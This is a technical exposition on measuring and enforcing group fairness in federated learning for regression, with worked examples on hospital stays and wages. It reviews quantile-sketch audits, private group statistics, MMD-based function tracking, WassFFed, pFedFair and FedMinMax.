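Suppose hospital 1 has 800 men and 200 women, and hospital 2 has 200 men and 300 women. Hospital 1 then has two thirds of all patients, 80% of the men and 40% of the women. The model predicts an average stay of 5 days for both sexes at hospital 1 and 8 days for both at hospital 2, so neither hospital has a gap. Across the population, the average prediction is $0.8\times5+0.2\times8=5.6$ days for men and $0.4\times5+0.6\times8=6.8$ days for women, a gap of 1.2 days. If the server weighted both groups by hospital size, its estimate would be 6 days for each, with no gap.

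### What clients can add up

As with approval rates, the server can still get the right averages from totals, here each group's number of patients and predicted days:

| | Men | Men's total days | Women | Women's total days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital 1 | 800 | 4,000 | 200 | 1,000 |
| Hospital 2 | 200 | 1,600 | 300 | 2,400 |
| Sum | 1,000 | 5,600 | 500 | 3,400 |

Dividing each group's total days by its count gives averages of 5.6 and 6.8 days. Each group's mean squared error or average signed error can be computed the same way from its total loss or total error. Mean parity, error parity and bounded group loss therefore need only two numbers per group from each client. Rychener and colleagues call such criteria client-decomposable.

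### How clients differ, and what that does to the gaps

Client heterogeneity covers several kinds of difference. For average predictions, some algebra shows where each one enters. Let $m_{k,a}$ be the average prediction for group $a$ at client $k$ and $m_a$ the average over all clients. Then

$$m_a-m_b=\sum_k\frac{\pi_{k|a}+\pi_{k|b}}{2}\,(m_{k,a}-m_{k,b})+\sum_k(\pi_{k|a}-\pi_{k|b})\,\frac{m_{k,a}+m_{k,b}}{2}.$$

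The left-hand sum combines the gaps inside clients. The right-hand sum, a composition term, comes from the groups being spread differently across clients. At the two hospitals, the composition term accounts for all 1.2 days.

If each group is spread over the clients in the same proportions, the global gap comes only from gaps inside clients, so local group fairness guarantees global group fairness. This holds for whole distributions as well as averages, because groups with matching distributions inside every client also combine them with the same weights. The server can check whether the proportions match using only the group counts from each client. If the proportions differ but both groups have the same average prediction inside every client, the global gap in averages is at most the share of one group that would have to change clients to match the other group's proportions, multiplied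 by the difference between the highest and lowest client averages. In the hospital example, this bound is $0.4\times3=1.2$ days, which equals the actual gap. *LoGoFair* also attributes the mismatch between local and global bias to uneven group shares, and credits Hamman and Dutta (2024) with a proof, for classification, that neither kind of fairness implies the other.

Feature distributions can differ between clients. One hospital may treat older patients, so a shared model predicts longer stays for everyone there. This violates client fairness, but it creates a gap between groups across the population only if the groups are also unevenly spread across clients. Features can also differ between groups within one client. A clinic that admits women only when they are severely ill will show a large local gap between women and men that may nearly vanish in the population.

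**Outcome levels.** Clients' average outcomes can differ for reasons that the features don't capture. For example, two firms of equal size might have staff with identical recorded features, but one pays an average of 60,000 dollars and the other 40,000. Men are 80% of the staff at the better-paying firm, and women are 80% at the other. A shared model that does not know the firm predicts 50,000 for everyone, which satisfies all three scopes of fairness. But women earn 44,000 on average and men 56,000, so the predictions are on average 6,000 too high for women and 6,000 too low for men. Letting the model use the firm removes these errors but creates a global gap of 12,000 dollars between men's and women's average predictions, even though men and women at the same firm still get the same prediction.

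The relation between features and outcomes can differ between clients. Suppose a year of experience adds 1,000 dollars to pay at one firm and 3,000 at another. The firms have equal size, equal average pay and the same spread of experience. At both, half the staff are women, who have five years less experience on average than the men. A shared linear model learns that a year of experience adds 2,000 dollars, so it predicts a pay gap of 10,000 dollars at both firms. The true gaps are 5,000 and 15,000. On average, the model underestimates women's pay by 2,500 dollars at the first firm and overestimates it by 2,500 at the second. These errors cancel in the pooled data, so only a check inside each firm will find them.

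A client that holds 90% of each group's records contributes 90% of each group's global distribution, so its gap nearly determines the global gap, and serious gaps at small clients barely affect it. Gaps measured at small clients are also noisy. If ten women and ten men receive predictions drawn from the same normal distribution, chance will typically make their averages differ by about 0.36 standard deviations. With 1,000 of each, the typical difference is 0.036. A rule that every client's measured gap must fall below a fixed tolerance will therefore flag some small clients that are fair.

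How much fairness at one scope carries over to the other varies a lot with the data. In classification tests reported in *The Cost of Local and Global Fairness in Federated Learning* (2025), enforcing local fairness reduced global disparity by 89.8% on Adult and 67.7% on ACSPublicCoverage, a census task about public health insurance, but by only 20% on HM10000, a set of skin-lesion images. Enforcing global fairness reduced local disparity by 45% on Adult and 42% on HM10000, but increased it by 58% on ACSPublicCoverage. Enforcing both reduced accuracy more as the clients became more different. No comparable measurements seem to exist for numeric targets.

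### An audit from quantiles

Checking full demographic parity takes more than two numbers per group. Charpentier, Fernandes Machado and colleagues (2026), in *Federated Measurement of Demographic Disparities from Quantile Sketches*, a separate work from the paper on localized parity, designed an audit that takes a single round of messages:

1. Each client sends, for each group, the number of people and $L$ quantiles of their predictions, at the levels $u_\ell=(\ell-\tfrac12)/L$. With $L=5$ these are the predictions at ranks 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9.
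2. For each group, the server treats a client's quantiles as $L$ points of equal weight and mixes the clients' cumulative distributions with the weights $\pi_{k|a}$.
3. It reads the quantiles of each mixed distribution at the same levels.
4. It averages the groups' quantiles, weighted by group size, to get the barycenter, and computes the disparity

$$U=\sum_a r_a\,W_2(\text{group }a,\text{ barycenter})^2,$$

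where $r_a$ is group $a$'s share of the population. With two groups, $U=r_ar_bW_2(a,b)^2$. This is the formula from the discussion of full parity, so if the model's predictions are the best possible, the audit also gives the smallest increase in mean squared error that full parity would cause.

The server has to mix the cumulative distributions in step 2 because averaging the clients' quantiles would preserve the mean but lose the spread between clients. Suppose half of a group is at one client, with predictions uniform between 20 and 30, and the other half is at another, with predictions uniform between 30 and 40. The pooled predictions are uniform between 20 and 40. Averaging the two quantile functions $20+10u$ and $30+10u$ gives $25+10u$, which is uniform between 25 and 35. The person at rank 0.9 in the pooled group has a prediction of 38, but the averaged quantile function gives 34.

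Now suppose a second group of equal size has predictions uniform between 25 and 35 at both clients. A server that averaged quantiles across clients would compute identical distributions for the two groups, but the true $W_2$ distance between them is 2.9 and $U$ is 2.1.

With $L=5$, one client in this example sends 21, 23, 25, 27 and 29, and the other sends 31, 33, 35, 37 and 39. The server sorts the ten points, gives each a weight of a tenth, and estimates the quantiles as 21, 25, 29, 33 and 37. The true values are 22, 26, 30, 34 and 38, so the coarse grid makes every estimate one unit too low. With 50 quantiles, the error falls to 0.1.

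Charpentier and colleagues prove that the error in $U$ is of the order

$$\frac1L+\sqrt{\frac{\log L}{n_{\min}}},$$

where $n_{\min}$ is the size of the smallest group at any client. The proof assumes that predictions lie in a bounded range and that their density has no gaps or spikes. If the server joins the quantiles with straight lines instead of steps and integrates exactly, the $1/L$ term improves to $1/L^2$ for smooth distributions at no extra communication cost. The other term depends on people. With 50 quantiles and a smallest group of 40, the two terms are 0.02 and 0.31 before constants, so sending more quantiles would hardly improve the guarantee. The guarantee is probably pessimistic when the smallest group belongs to a client with little weight in the mixture.

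### What the audit found

In a simulation with scores between 0 and 1 and 10,000 people in two balanced groups, the true disparity was $U=0.0076$, which corresponds to a $W_2$ distance of about 0.17 between the groups' score distributions. The estimate stabilized with a few dozen quantiles, and Charpentier and colleagues report stable results with 25 to 100.

They then used COMPAS, a risk score from 1 to 10 for reoffending, with 3,696 African-American and 2,454 white defendants. They subtracted a random number between 0 and 1 from each score to make it continuous. In the pooled data, the averages were 4.87 and 3.23 and the $W_2$ distance was 1.78. They divided the same people among five artificial clients in three ways, which leaves the pooled distance unchanged:

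| How people reached the clients | $W_2$ at clients 1 to 5 |
|---|---|
| At random | 1.68, 1.73, 1.91, 1.89, 1.74 |
| High scorers of both groups towards client 5 | 0.55, 1.03, 1.13, 1.01, 0.63 |
| High scorers of one group towards client 5, of the other towards client 1 | 5.68, 1.90, 1.03, 3.63, 6.88 |

When both groups are sorted in the same direction, people at one client have similar scores, so the groups can differ only a little there. Much of the disparity comes from the groups' uneven distribution across clients, with African-American defendants making up 43% of client 1 and 75% of client 5. The clients' local values of $U$, weighted by size, average 0.19, a quarter of the global value of 0.76. When the groups are sorted in opposite directions, client 5 alone has a $U$ of 11.6, fifteen times the global value.

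The same thing happened with predicted probabilities of a high income on Adult. The pooled $W_2$ between predictions for Black and white people was 0.18, and same-direction sorting left a $W_2$ of 0.03 to 0.14 within clients. Stronger sorting and more clients both required more quantiles to reach the same accuracy.

These tests use continuous scores and artificial clients, and neither dataset has a numeric true outcome. The missing outcome matters little for this audit because demographic parity does not depend on it, and the steps would be the same for premiums or wages. Clients could also send quantiles of the per-person losses, which would let the server measure risk parity, but nobody appears to have tried this.

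### Splitting the disparity into parts

Charpentier and colleagues also use the quantiles to diagnose where a disparity comes from. For each group they compute the averaged-quantile distribution, the one that gave 25 to 35 above, and compare it with the correct mixture. The result is an exact identity,

$$U=V_{\text{mix}}+V_{\text{bar}}+R,\qquad |R|\le2\sqrt{V_{\text{mix}}V_{\text{bar}}}.$$

$V_{\text{mix}}$ is the average squared $W_2$ distance between each group's mixture and its averaged-quantile distribution. $V_{\text{bar}}$ is the average squared distance between the averaged-quantile distributions and the barycenter. $R$ is an interaction term that can be negative. They advise reading a dominant $V_{\text{mix}}$ as a sign of selection, meaning that how people reach clients differs by group, and a dominant $V_{\text{bar}}$ as a sign of differences between clients within each group.

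The advice for $V_{\text{bar}}$ conflicts with a result in the same paper. If a group's predictions have the same distribution at every client, then $V_{\text{mix}}=0$ and $V_{\text{bar}}$ is the entire disparity, even when there are no differences between clients.

The advice can also fail when selection is the only cause. Suppose predictions are uniform between 20 and 30 for everyone at client 1 and between 30 and 40 for everyone at client 2. Two groups are equally large, with 80% of one at client 1 and 80% of the other at client 2. Both clients treat the groups identically, so the disparity would vanish if the groups were spread evenly. The identity gives $10.3=5.3+13.0-8.0$. $V_{\text{bar}}$ dominates, so the auditor would wrongly dismiss selection as the cause. A safer method is for the server to compute each client's local disparity from the same quantiles and compare it with the global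 disparity and the group counts.

### Small groups and private measurement

The audit reveals individual predictions when a group is small. If a client has three women and sends five quantiles of their predictions, the 0.1 and 0.3 quantiles are the lowest prediction, the 0.5 quantile is the middle one, and the 0.7 and 0.9 quantiles are the highest, so the server receives all three predictions exactly. Charpentier and colleagues give no formal privacy guarantee and recommend safeguards such as a minimum group size, secure aggregation or differential privacy.

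A minimum group size removes people from the audit if their group is small at their client, so a minority spread thinly over many clients may be mostly excluded. Secure aggregation reveals only sums, but the audit as designed requires each client's quantiles separately. The weighted sum of those quantiles gives the wrong distribution, the averaged-quantile one.

Counts on a shared grid avoid that problem but require fixing the range of predictions in advance. Suppose each client in the uniform example has 100 people from the group and counts how many have predictions up to 25, 30, 35 and 40. Client 1 sends 50, 100, 100, 100 and client 2 sends 0, 0, 50, 100. The sums 50, 100, 150 and 200, out of 200 people, give the correct cumulative distribution of the pooled group. Secure aggregation can compute these sums, and the area between two groups' curves gives $W_1$. To add differential privacy,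 clients would send the number of people in each interval rather than cumulative counts, because one person then affects only one count.

Systems that could compute statistics for each group across the population already run at scale. *Federated Analytics in Practice* (Srinivas, Cormode and colleagues, 2024) describes Meta's system for computing statistics on data that stays on phones. Phones send encrypted reports to trusted hardware, which proves to each phone what code it is running, adds up the reports, drops categories with too few people and adds noise. Analysts can request counts, averages and quantiles for chosen categories, and the team tested the system on nearly 100 million Android devices. They did not build it for fairness, but a sensitive attribute could serve as a category if it were stored on the phones.

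Other researchers have collected group counts privately for fairness, so far with yes-or-no labels. In *Privacy-Preserving Group Fairness in Cross-Device Federated Learning* (Pentyala, Neophytou and colleagues, 2025), which first appeared as *PrivFairFL* in 2022, each client splits its numbers into random pieces for several servers. In the three-server version, no single server can recover a client's numbers, but any two could by combining their pieces. The servers jointly compute the totals and add noise before anyone sees the result. Besides counts by group and label, they collect each group's ROC curve, the shares of positive and negative cases that score above each threshold. Without the split by label, the same counts would give the cumulative distribution that a regression audit needs.

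In *Privacy-preserving and Fairness-aware Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning*, El Bacha, Akram and colleagues replace the extra servers with ordinary secure aggregation. Each client sends six masked numbers: its record counts for the four combinations of gender and label, and two entries that mark its own group. The server uses the totals to reweight the training records. On film ratings from 75 users, converted to like or dislike, this reduced the equalized-odds gap from 0.141 to 0.014, while accuracy fell from 62.4% to 62.0%. Their algorithm adds differential-privacy noise to the model updates but not to the group totals the server receives. Repeating the count without one user would therefore reveal that user's gender.

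Juarez and Korolova (2022), in *You Can't Fix What You Can't Measure*, let each phone add its own noise, so that nobody has to trust a server. They measure the difference between two groups' average model performance, where each phone has a performance value $v$ between $-1$ and 1. In one of their two mechanisms, a phone does the following:

1. It reports its true group with probability $e^\epsilon/(1+e^\epsilon)$ and the other group otherwise.
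2. If it reported the wrong group, it sets $v$ to 0, so that on average it adds nothing to that group's total.
3. It rounds $v$ to 1 with probability $(1+v)/2$ and to $-1$ otherwise, which preserves the value on average.
4. It flips the sign with probability $1/(1+e^\epsilon)$ and sends the result.

The server adds up the reports for each group and divides by the group's size and by a constant that corrects for the flips, about 0.34 when $\epsilon=1$. The estimate is right on average, and each phone's report is $\epsilon$-differentially private. Replacing $v$ with a clipped and rescaled squared error would make this a private test of error parity for regression, but clipping would understate the error of any group with many very large misses. Each phone counts once, however many records it holds, so the result can differ from the group's average loss per record.

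This mechanism needs many clients to keep the error small. For an error below 0.01 with 99% probability, it needs $\epsilon=1.86$ with 10 million phones and $\epsilon=0.63$ with 100 million. With 100,000 phones, $\epsilon=1.86$ guarantees only an error below 0.1. Juarez and Korolova found that the error stays moderate for fairly small groups but rises quickly for groups with less than 1% of the clients.

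## Matching the groups' predictions during training

Once an audit has found a gap between the groups, a developer can shrink it while the model trains by adding the gap to the loss. Training then looks for the parameters $w$ that minimise

$$E[\ell(\hat Y,Y)]+\lambda\,\mathrm{MMD}^2 ,$$

where $\ell$ is the usual prediction loss and MMD compares the predictions for groups $a$ and $b$ across all clients. The number $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy the model gives up for parity. Nobody knows beforehand which $\lambda$ leaves which gap, so developers train with many values and choose among the results. The constraint that Wang and colleagues use works the other way round, since the designer fixes the remaining gap first.

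### Which distance to penalise

Models learn from small batches of records, which tend to overstate the gap between the groups' predictions. *Metrizing Fairness* (Rychener, Taşkesen and Kuhn, 2022) proves for pooled data that the penalty computed from a sample is on average at least as large as the true one. For example, if ten predictions from each group come from the same normal distribution, the squared MMD introduced below averages 0.11 standard deviations, although the true value is zero. For squared MMD, the bias comes from pairs that match a person with themselves, and the paper shows how to correct for it.

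The federated experiments use an MMD with the distance kernel, which can be written $\kappa(x,y)=\tfrac12(|x|+|y|-|x-y|)$. (The kernel is $\kappa$ here because $k$ numbers the clients.) With it,

$$\mathrm{MMD}^2=\int\bigl(G_a(t)-G_b(t)\bigr)^2dt ,$$

the squared gap between the groups' cumulative distributions, added up over all cut-offs. $W_1$ adds up the same gap without squaring it. For the hospital patients with equal averages, the squared MMD is 0.64 days. Unlike the kernel in the earlier example, this one has no width $h$ to choose.

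### Function tracking, step by step

Squared MMD is an average over pairs of people, and different clients often hold the two members of a pair. Averaging the clients' own gaps does not help, as the swapped example showed. Function tracking, the method of Rychener and colleagues (2025), gives each client a small sample of everybody's predictions to use as the other half of each pair:

1. Before training, each client reports how many people it has in each group. The server returns the weights $\alpha_{k,a}=\pi_{k|a}/\nu_k$, which compare client $k$'s share of group $a$ with its share of all records.
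2. At the start of each round, the server collects the current model's predictions for a random sample of people from each group, drawn from all clients. This gives two lists of plain numbers, $S_a$ and $S_b$.
3. The server sends the model and both lists to the clients that take part in the round.
4. Each client builds a function that scores how much more a prediction $v$ resembles group $a$'s list than group $b$'s:
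$$c(v)=\frac1{|S_a|}\sum_{s\in S_a}\kappa(v,s)-\frac1{|S_b|}\sum_{s\in S_b}\kappa(v,s).$$
5. The client takes several gradient steps on its own prediction loss plus $\lambda f_k$, where
$$f_k=2\,\bigl(\alpha_{k,a}\,E_k[c(\hat Y)\mid A=a]-\alpha_{k,b}\,E_k[c(\hat Y)\mid A=b]\bigr).$$
6. The server averages the clients' updates, as in FedAvg, and draws new lists for the next round.

In the earlier two-hospital example, hospital 1's men get a weight of 1.2 and its women 0.6, because it has more than its share of the men and less than its share of the women.

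With the distance kernel, the slope of $c$ at $v$ is the share of group $b$'s list below $v$ minus the share of group $a$'s. Suppose the lists are the predicted stays 6, 7, 8, 9, 10 for group $a$ and 2, 5, 8, 11, 14 for group $b$, and a client has one patient from group $b$ with a prediction of 12 days. All of group $a$'s list is below 12, but only four fifths of group $b$'s. Group $b$ has too many long predictions, so the penalty lowers this one, with a strength proportional to the difference in shares, 0.2. At 10.5 days the difference is 0.4, so the effect is twice as strong. At 4 days the penalty raises the prediction. The prediction for a patient from group $a$ would move the opposite way in each case. The client needs only the ten numbers to calculate this, and it never learns which patients they belong to.

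### Why the gradient is right at first and then drifts

Changing the model changes both predictions in every pair. Because the kernel is symmetric, the two changes contribute equally, on average, to the gradient of the squared MMD. A client can therefore treat one prediction in each pair as fixed and double the result, hence the factor 2 in $f_k$. The lists are random samples from the groups, so the clients' combined gradient equals the true gradient on average. Rychener and colleagues prove this for the moment when the server has just drawn the lists.

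The lists are out of date after one local step because the model has changed. The effect is easiest to see in an invented example with the kernel $\kappa(x,y)=xy$, which compares only averages. Suppose the groups' average predictions differ by 2 days and, considering only the penalty, each local step removes a tenth of the gap in the lists. If the lists were updated at every step, the gap would shrink by a tenth each time and reach 0.4 days after 15 steps. With fixed lists, every step removes 0.2 days, so the gap closes after 10 steps and is 1 day in the other direction after 15. New lists in the next round reverse the direction of the correction, so the errors do not build up from round to round. The experiments used 50 local passes per round with smaller effective steps, but the example suggests why a large $\lambda$ calls for fewer local steps.

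### What it costs and what the theory covers

The lists add little traffic if the model is large. Two lists of 100 numbers add 0.02% to a model with a million parameters, but about 12% to the network with 16 hidden units in one of the experiments. The server also needs predictions from the current model, so some clients must receive it and reply before training starts. If the clients are phones that often drop out, this extra exchange probably matters more than the added traffic.

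The convergence theorem concerns the average squared size of the gradient, which is zero where no small change to the model improves the objective. With $T$ rounds, $q$ clients per round and $M$ local steps, it shrinks at the rate

$$O\!\left(\frac1{T}+\frac1{\sqrt{qMT}}+\frac1{M^{1/3}T^{2/3}}\right),$$

which matches FedAvg without a fairness penalty. The theorem promises a point where progress stops, not the best possible model.

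The theorem also assumes that the loss and the kernel have bounded slopes that change gradually. Squared error violates this because its slope grows without limit as the error grows, so the theorem covers ordinary least-squares regression only if predictions and outcomes stay within a fixed range. A developer could instead use the Huber loss, which meets the assumption because it is quadratic for small errors and linear for large ones. The published experiments use the distance kernel, which has a kink at $x=y$, so strictly speaking the theorem doesn't cover them, although such kinks rarely stop gradient methods from working.

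### Privacy noise as a wider kernel

The lists contain real predictions, so a client could recognise a person by an unusual one. Rychener and colleagues propose adding random noise to every listed number. For kernels that depend only on the difference $x-y$, they prove that the noisy lists give, on average, the exact gradient for the original kernel blurred by the noise. Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ turns a Gaussian kernel of width $h$ into one of width $\sqrt{h^2+\sigma^2}$ with a lower peak, which a larger $\lambda$ can offset.

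Noise therefore changes which differences the penalty detects. As a Gaussian kernel widens, squared MMD approaches $(m_a-m_b)^2/h^2$, where $m_a$ and $m_b$ are the groups' average predictions, so the penalty shifts from enforcing demographic parity towards enforcing only mean parity. The hospital groups have equal averages but different spreads. Noise of 10 days widens a 2-day kernel to 10.2 days, and the groups' MMD falls from 0.57 to 0.12 even after the kernel's peak height is restored.

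If the hospital caps predictions at 60 days, hiding one prediction with $\epsilon=1$ requires Laplace noise with a standard deviation of about 85 days, and the privacy guarantee weakens with every round that reuses the same patient. The ratio of noise to range is the same in classification, but classification scores often spread over much of the range from 0 to 1, while most hospital stays differ by a few days. The proof also leaves out the distance kernel, which is unbounded, and none of the experiments add the noise.

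### The experiments use yes-or-no outcomes

Rychener and colleagues tested the method on three classification tasks. They trained the models with the distance kernel and judged them by the gap in positive predictions between the groups. They report the comparisons as curves of accuracy against unfairness.

- **Simulated data.** On the ten swapped clients described earlier, function tracking kept its accuracy as $\lambda$ rose and matched training on pooled data. FairFed, an earlier method that adjusts the clients' weights in the average for the sake of fairness, had the same trouble there as penalties inside each client. In a further test that moved the clients gradually from identical to fully swapped data, function tracking stayed steady while the other two got worse.
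- **Crime in American communities.** The clients were states, and the groups were communities above and below the median share of Black residents. Function tracking and FairFed both came close to pooled training, and penalties inside each state did worse.
- **COMPAS.** Three clients held 5,278 defendants, split by age at 25 and 45. Local penalties did as well as function tracking until the gap had to fall below 0.1, where they lost a lot of accuracy. Function tracking remained competitive down to 0.05, then became both less accurate and less fair as $\lambda$ grew.

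The paper attributes that last result to sampling noise in the lists, and a rough calculation supports this explanation. Near the median, the difference in cumulative shares estimated from two lists of 100 has a standard deviation of 0.07. If the true difference is 0.05, the estimate has the wrong sign in about a quarter of rounds. On the crime data, lists of 20 gave poor results and lists of 50 were enough.

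The outcome in the crime data is a rate, which Charpentier and colleagues predict as a number in their work on localized parity. Rychener and colleagues instead converted it to a binary label for whether the rate is above the national average. Their definitions cover numeric targets and their algorithm doesn't require a binary label, so extending it to regression is straightforward in theory, but nobody appears to have tested this.

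### Moving every client towards one barycenter

*WassFFed* (Han, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) replaces the penalty on pairs with a common target. Each client sorts its model's outputs for each group into 100 bins between 0 and 1 and sends the histograms to the server. The server pools them by group and computes a barycenter of the groups. For each group at each client, it then computes a transport plan, a table of how much probability should move from each bin to each bin of the barycenter. Clients train on a weighted sum of the prediction loss and the distance the plan would move their outputs.

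The target is the same for every group at every client, so the method aims at global, local and client fairness together. Han and colleagues present this as an advantage, because local and global models then agree. It can be a disadvantage for numeric predictions. If one hospital's patients stay 5 days on average and another's 8, the method pulls both hospitals' predictions towards one distribution, even when women and men at each hospital already get identical predictions.

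They tested it on Adult, COMPAS and CelebA, where the model predicts from a photograph whether a person is smiling. Four clients held the data, and gender and race defined four groups. The table shows the split with the strongest differences between clients. The gap is the largest difference in the rate of positive predictions between any two groups, in percentage points.

| | Adult: accuracy | Gap | COMPAS: accuracy | Gap | CelebA: accuracy | Gap |
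|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 84.2% | 21.3 | 68.6% | 30.1 | 89.5% | 25.1 |
| Barycenter within each client | 80.6% | 10.1 | 64.9% | 22.0 | 87.9% | 19.7 |
| WassFFed | 81.4% | 9.4 | 63.4% | 12.4 | 87.1% | 13.1 |

The global barycenter reduces the gap more than separate local ones, but with some loss of accuracy on two of the three datasets. Differences between clients cannot fully explain the larger reduction. When Han and colleagues made the clients' group shares almost identical, the local version still left a gap of 19.9 points on COMPAS, compared with 13.3 for WassFFed. Each client has so little data that noisy local barycenters may account for part of this difference.

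The privacy protection is weaker than it looks. The method moves an output to a random bin with probability 0.15. Han and colleagues give the privacy level as the logarithm of that probability, which is negative and so cannot be $\epsilon$. A bin is 568 times more likely to appear when it is the person's true bin than when another bin is, so by the definition of differential privacy, $\epsilon=\ln 568\approx6.3$ for each round.

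Regression would need different bins. If wages run up to a million dollars, 100 equal bins are each 10,000 dollars wide and most people fall into the first fifteen, so bins on a logarithmic scale would fit better. The barycenter would also need to change. Han and colleagues minimise the average unsquared distance and weight all groups equally, so with two groups many distributions tie for the minimum. The size-weighted barycenter from the discussion of full parity has no such ties.

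### The case for a separate fair model at each client

Function tracking and WassFFed both produce one model for all clients. *pFedFair* (Lei, Gong and colleagues, 2025) argues that this is a poor choice when each client must satisfy parity among its own people and the clients have different majority groups. For a yes-or-no decision, a client loses the least accuracy in equalising two groups' rates by giving its smaller group the larger group's rate, since the errors then fall on fewer people. A firm with mostly men and a firm with mostly women therefore need different fair models, even if qualifications predict success identically at both. The paper's theorem gives a lower bound on the accuracy that a shared model loses. The bound as printed always equals zero because the absolute value is outside a sum of probabilities, but the proof uses the total variation distance, which has the absolute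 value inside the sum.

In pFedFair, the clients jointly train a global model mainly for accuracy. Each client also keeps its own model, trained with a fairness penalty on local data and a penalty for differing from the global parameters. In the Adult experiment, client 1 had 2,000 men and 400 women, and clients 2 to 5 each had 400 men and 2,000 women. The gap in the table is the sum of the differences for both labels, so it is twice the difference in positive predictions.

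| | Client 1: accuracy | Gap | Clients 2–5: average accuracy | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg, no fairness penalty | 85.1% | 0.188 | 87.2% | 0.266 |
| Fair training at each client alone | 81.9% | 0.037 | 85.4% | 0.030 |
| One global model with fairness penalties | 81.9% | 0.104 | 86.3% | 0.064 |
| pFedFair | 84.7% | 0.031 | 86.7% | 0.023 |

By training alone, Client 1 could have matched the shared fair model's accuracy with about a third of the fairness gap. pFedFair, which shares the accurate part and keeps the fair part local, worked much better, and its benefit grew as clients got smaller. With 50 clients, fair training alone averaged 75.0% accuracy with a gap of 0.036, while pFedFair averaged 84.4% with a gap of 0.043.

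Lei and colleagues test only classification, but their argument can also be derived for squared error. Suppose client 1 and the other clients have the same group sizes as before, and women's wages at every client follow the same distribution as men's but 20,000 dollars lower. If a perfect wage model must be corrected to give parity inside each client, the best single correction for all clients lowers men's predictions by 14,000 dollars and raises women's by 6,000. With wages in thousands of dollars, the mean squared error is then 169 at client 1 and 63 at the others. If each client uses its own best correction, the error is 56 everywhere. Regression is also more sensitive to group sizes than classification, because the best fair distribution is a weighted average of the groups' distributions. Clients with 60% and 90% men need different corrections, even though men are the majority at both.

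Separate models can leave a gap between groups across the whole population, which accuracy figures don't measure. In this example, client 1's predictions are 13,300 dollars higher than the other clients' for a comparable person, and client 1 employs 56% of the men but only 5% of the women. Men's average prediction across the population is therefore about 6,800 dollars higher than women's, even though every client satisfies parity. So the argument for client-specific models applies to local group fairness, but not when a regulator looks at the whole population.

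### What numeric predictions would change

Scores between 0 and 1 hide several choices that wages or hospital stays force on the developer.

Expressing wages in dollars instead of thousands of dollars multiplies squared error by a million but the distance-kernel penalty by only a thousand, so the same $\lambda$ has a thousandth of its former effect. Clients can avoid this by standardising the outcome with the overall mean and standard deviation, which the server can compute from sums.

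**Kernel width.** A Gaussian kernel pulls most strongly on predictions one width apart. At five widths the pull is about 30,000 times weaker, so two groups whose predictions start far apart may never move closer. If the width is too large, the kernel compares little more than the groups' average predictions. The server could reset the width each round from the typical distance between listed predictions, but that changes the objective during training, which the convergence theorem doesn't cover. The distance kernel avoids the problem because it has no width.

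**Outliers.** With the kernel $\kappa(x,y)=xy$, one predicted wage of a million dollars in a list of 50 that otherwise centres on 50,000 shifts the list's average by 19,000 dollars, which changes every client's gradient. With the distance kernel, the same prediction counts as one person in 50 above each cut-off it exceeds, however large it is. However, a list of 50 contains nobody from the top 1% of a group in 60% of rounds, so parity among the highest predictions needs longer lists.

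A developer who cares only about part of the range can also weight the squared gap inside the integral, for instance by giving zero weight to cut-offs below 10 days. The result is still a squared MMD with a valid kernel, so function tracking should work unchanged. This would be the training-time version of requiring parity only on an interval.

None of these adjustments settles whether a developer should use the penalty. Rychener and colleagues gave a regression example against it in 2022. An employer sets salaries by predicted skill. Younger candidates' skill equals their university grades, while older candidates' skill depends on experience that nobody recorded. The most accurate model predicts the younger candidates correctly and gives every older candidate the average. Full parity requires the older candidates' predictions to vary as much as the younger candidates' do, but the model can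 only vary them by grades, which are unrelated to older candidates' skill. Older candidates' salaries then differ for reasons unrelated to skill, and with equal numbers in both groups, the mean squared error rises by half.

The same paper gives a classification example that favours the penalty. The recorded outcomes are biased against one group, and the true outcomes depend only on a feature that both groups share equally. Parity raises the error against the recorded outcomes from 35% to 40%, but lowers the error against the true outcomes from 40% to 30%.

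## Equalising prediction error between groups

Matching distributions of predictions across clients is awkward because different clients may hold the data for the two people in each comparison. But a client can calculate each person's prediction error on its own by comparing the prediction with the true outcome, so adapting error-based fairness criteria from classification to regression requires little change.

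### A group's loss is a sum of client losses

Let $L_{k,a}$ be the average loss of the $n_{k,a}$ people from group $a$ at client $k$. The group's loss over all clients is

$$L_a=\sum_k\frac{n_{k,a}}{n_a}\,L_{k,a},$$

so, as with average predictions, the server needs only one loss and one count per group from each client. This works for any loss that scores one person at a time.

Gradients add up in the same way, which makes training simple too. Suppose a developer wants to minimise $\sum_a\mu_aL_a$, where the group weights $\mu_a$ sum to 1. Rearranging gives

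$$\sum_a\mu_aL_a=\sum_k\frac{n_k}{n}\sum_a\frac{n_{k,a}}{n_k}\,w_a\,L_{k,a},\qquad w_a=\frac{\mu_a}{n_a/n}.$$

This is the ordinary FedAvg objective with every person in group $a$ counted $w_a$ times. Clients need a few group weights from the server but don't need other people's predictions.

### FedMinMax: training for the worst-off group

FedMinMax, which Papadaki, Martinez and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Federating for Learning Group Fair Models*, looks for the model whose largest group loss is as small as possible. It treats training as a game in which the model lowers the weighted loss and an adversary moves weight towards the groups with the highest losses:

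1. The server sets each $\mu_a$ to the group's share of the population.
2. It sends the clients the model and the weights $w_a$.
3. Each client takes one gradient step on all its records, using the weights, and returns its new parameters and its loss for each group.
4. The server averages the parameters by client size and computes each $L_a$.
5. It adds $\eta L_a$ to each $\mu_a$, where $\eta$ is a step size, and then moves the weights to the nearest set that is non-negative and sums to 1.
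6. After the last round, it outputs the average of all rounds' models.

Suppose two groups of equal size have losses of 4 and 1, and $\eta=0.1$. The weights rise from 0.5 each to 0.9 and 0.6, and subtracting 0.25 from each gives 0.65 and 0.35, which sum to 1. If the losses stay the same, the group with the higher loss has all the weight after four rounds.

Papadaki, Martinez and colleagues prove in *Minimax Demographic Group Fairness in Federated Learning* (2022) that FedMinMax produces exactly the same model as the equivalent method on pooled data, given the same starting point and step sizes, so the pooled method's convergence guarantees carry over. The proof relies on each client taking a single full step per round, so FedMinMax lacks FedAvg's savings in communication. *Stochastic Smoothed Gradient Descent Ascent for Federated Minimax Optimization* (2023) presents a later method for this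 type of minimax problem that allows 10 to 30 local steps per round. Its fairness test compared accuracy across the ten categories of CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs.

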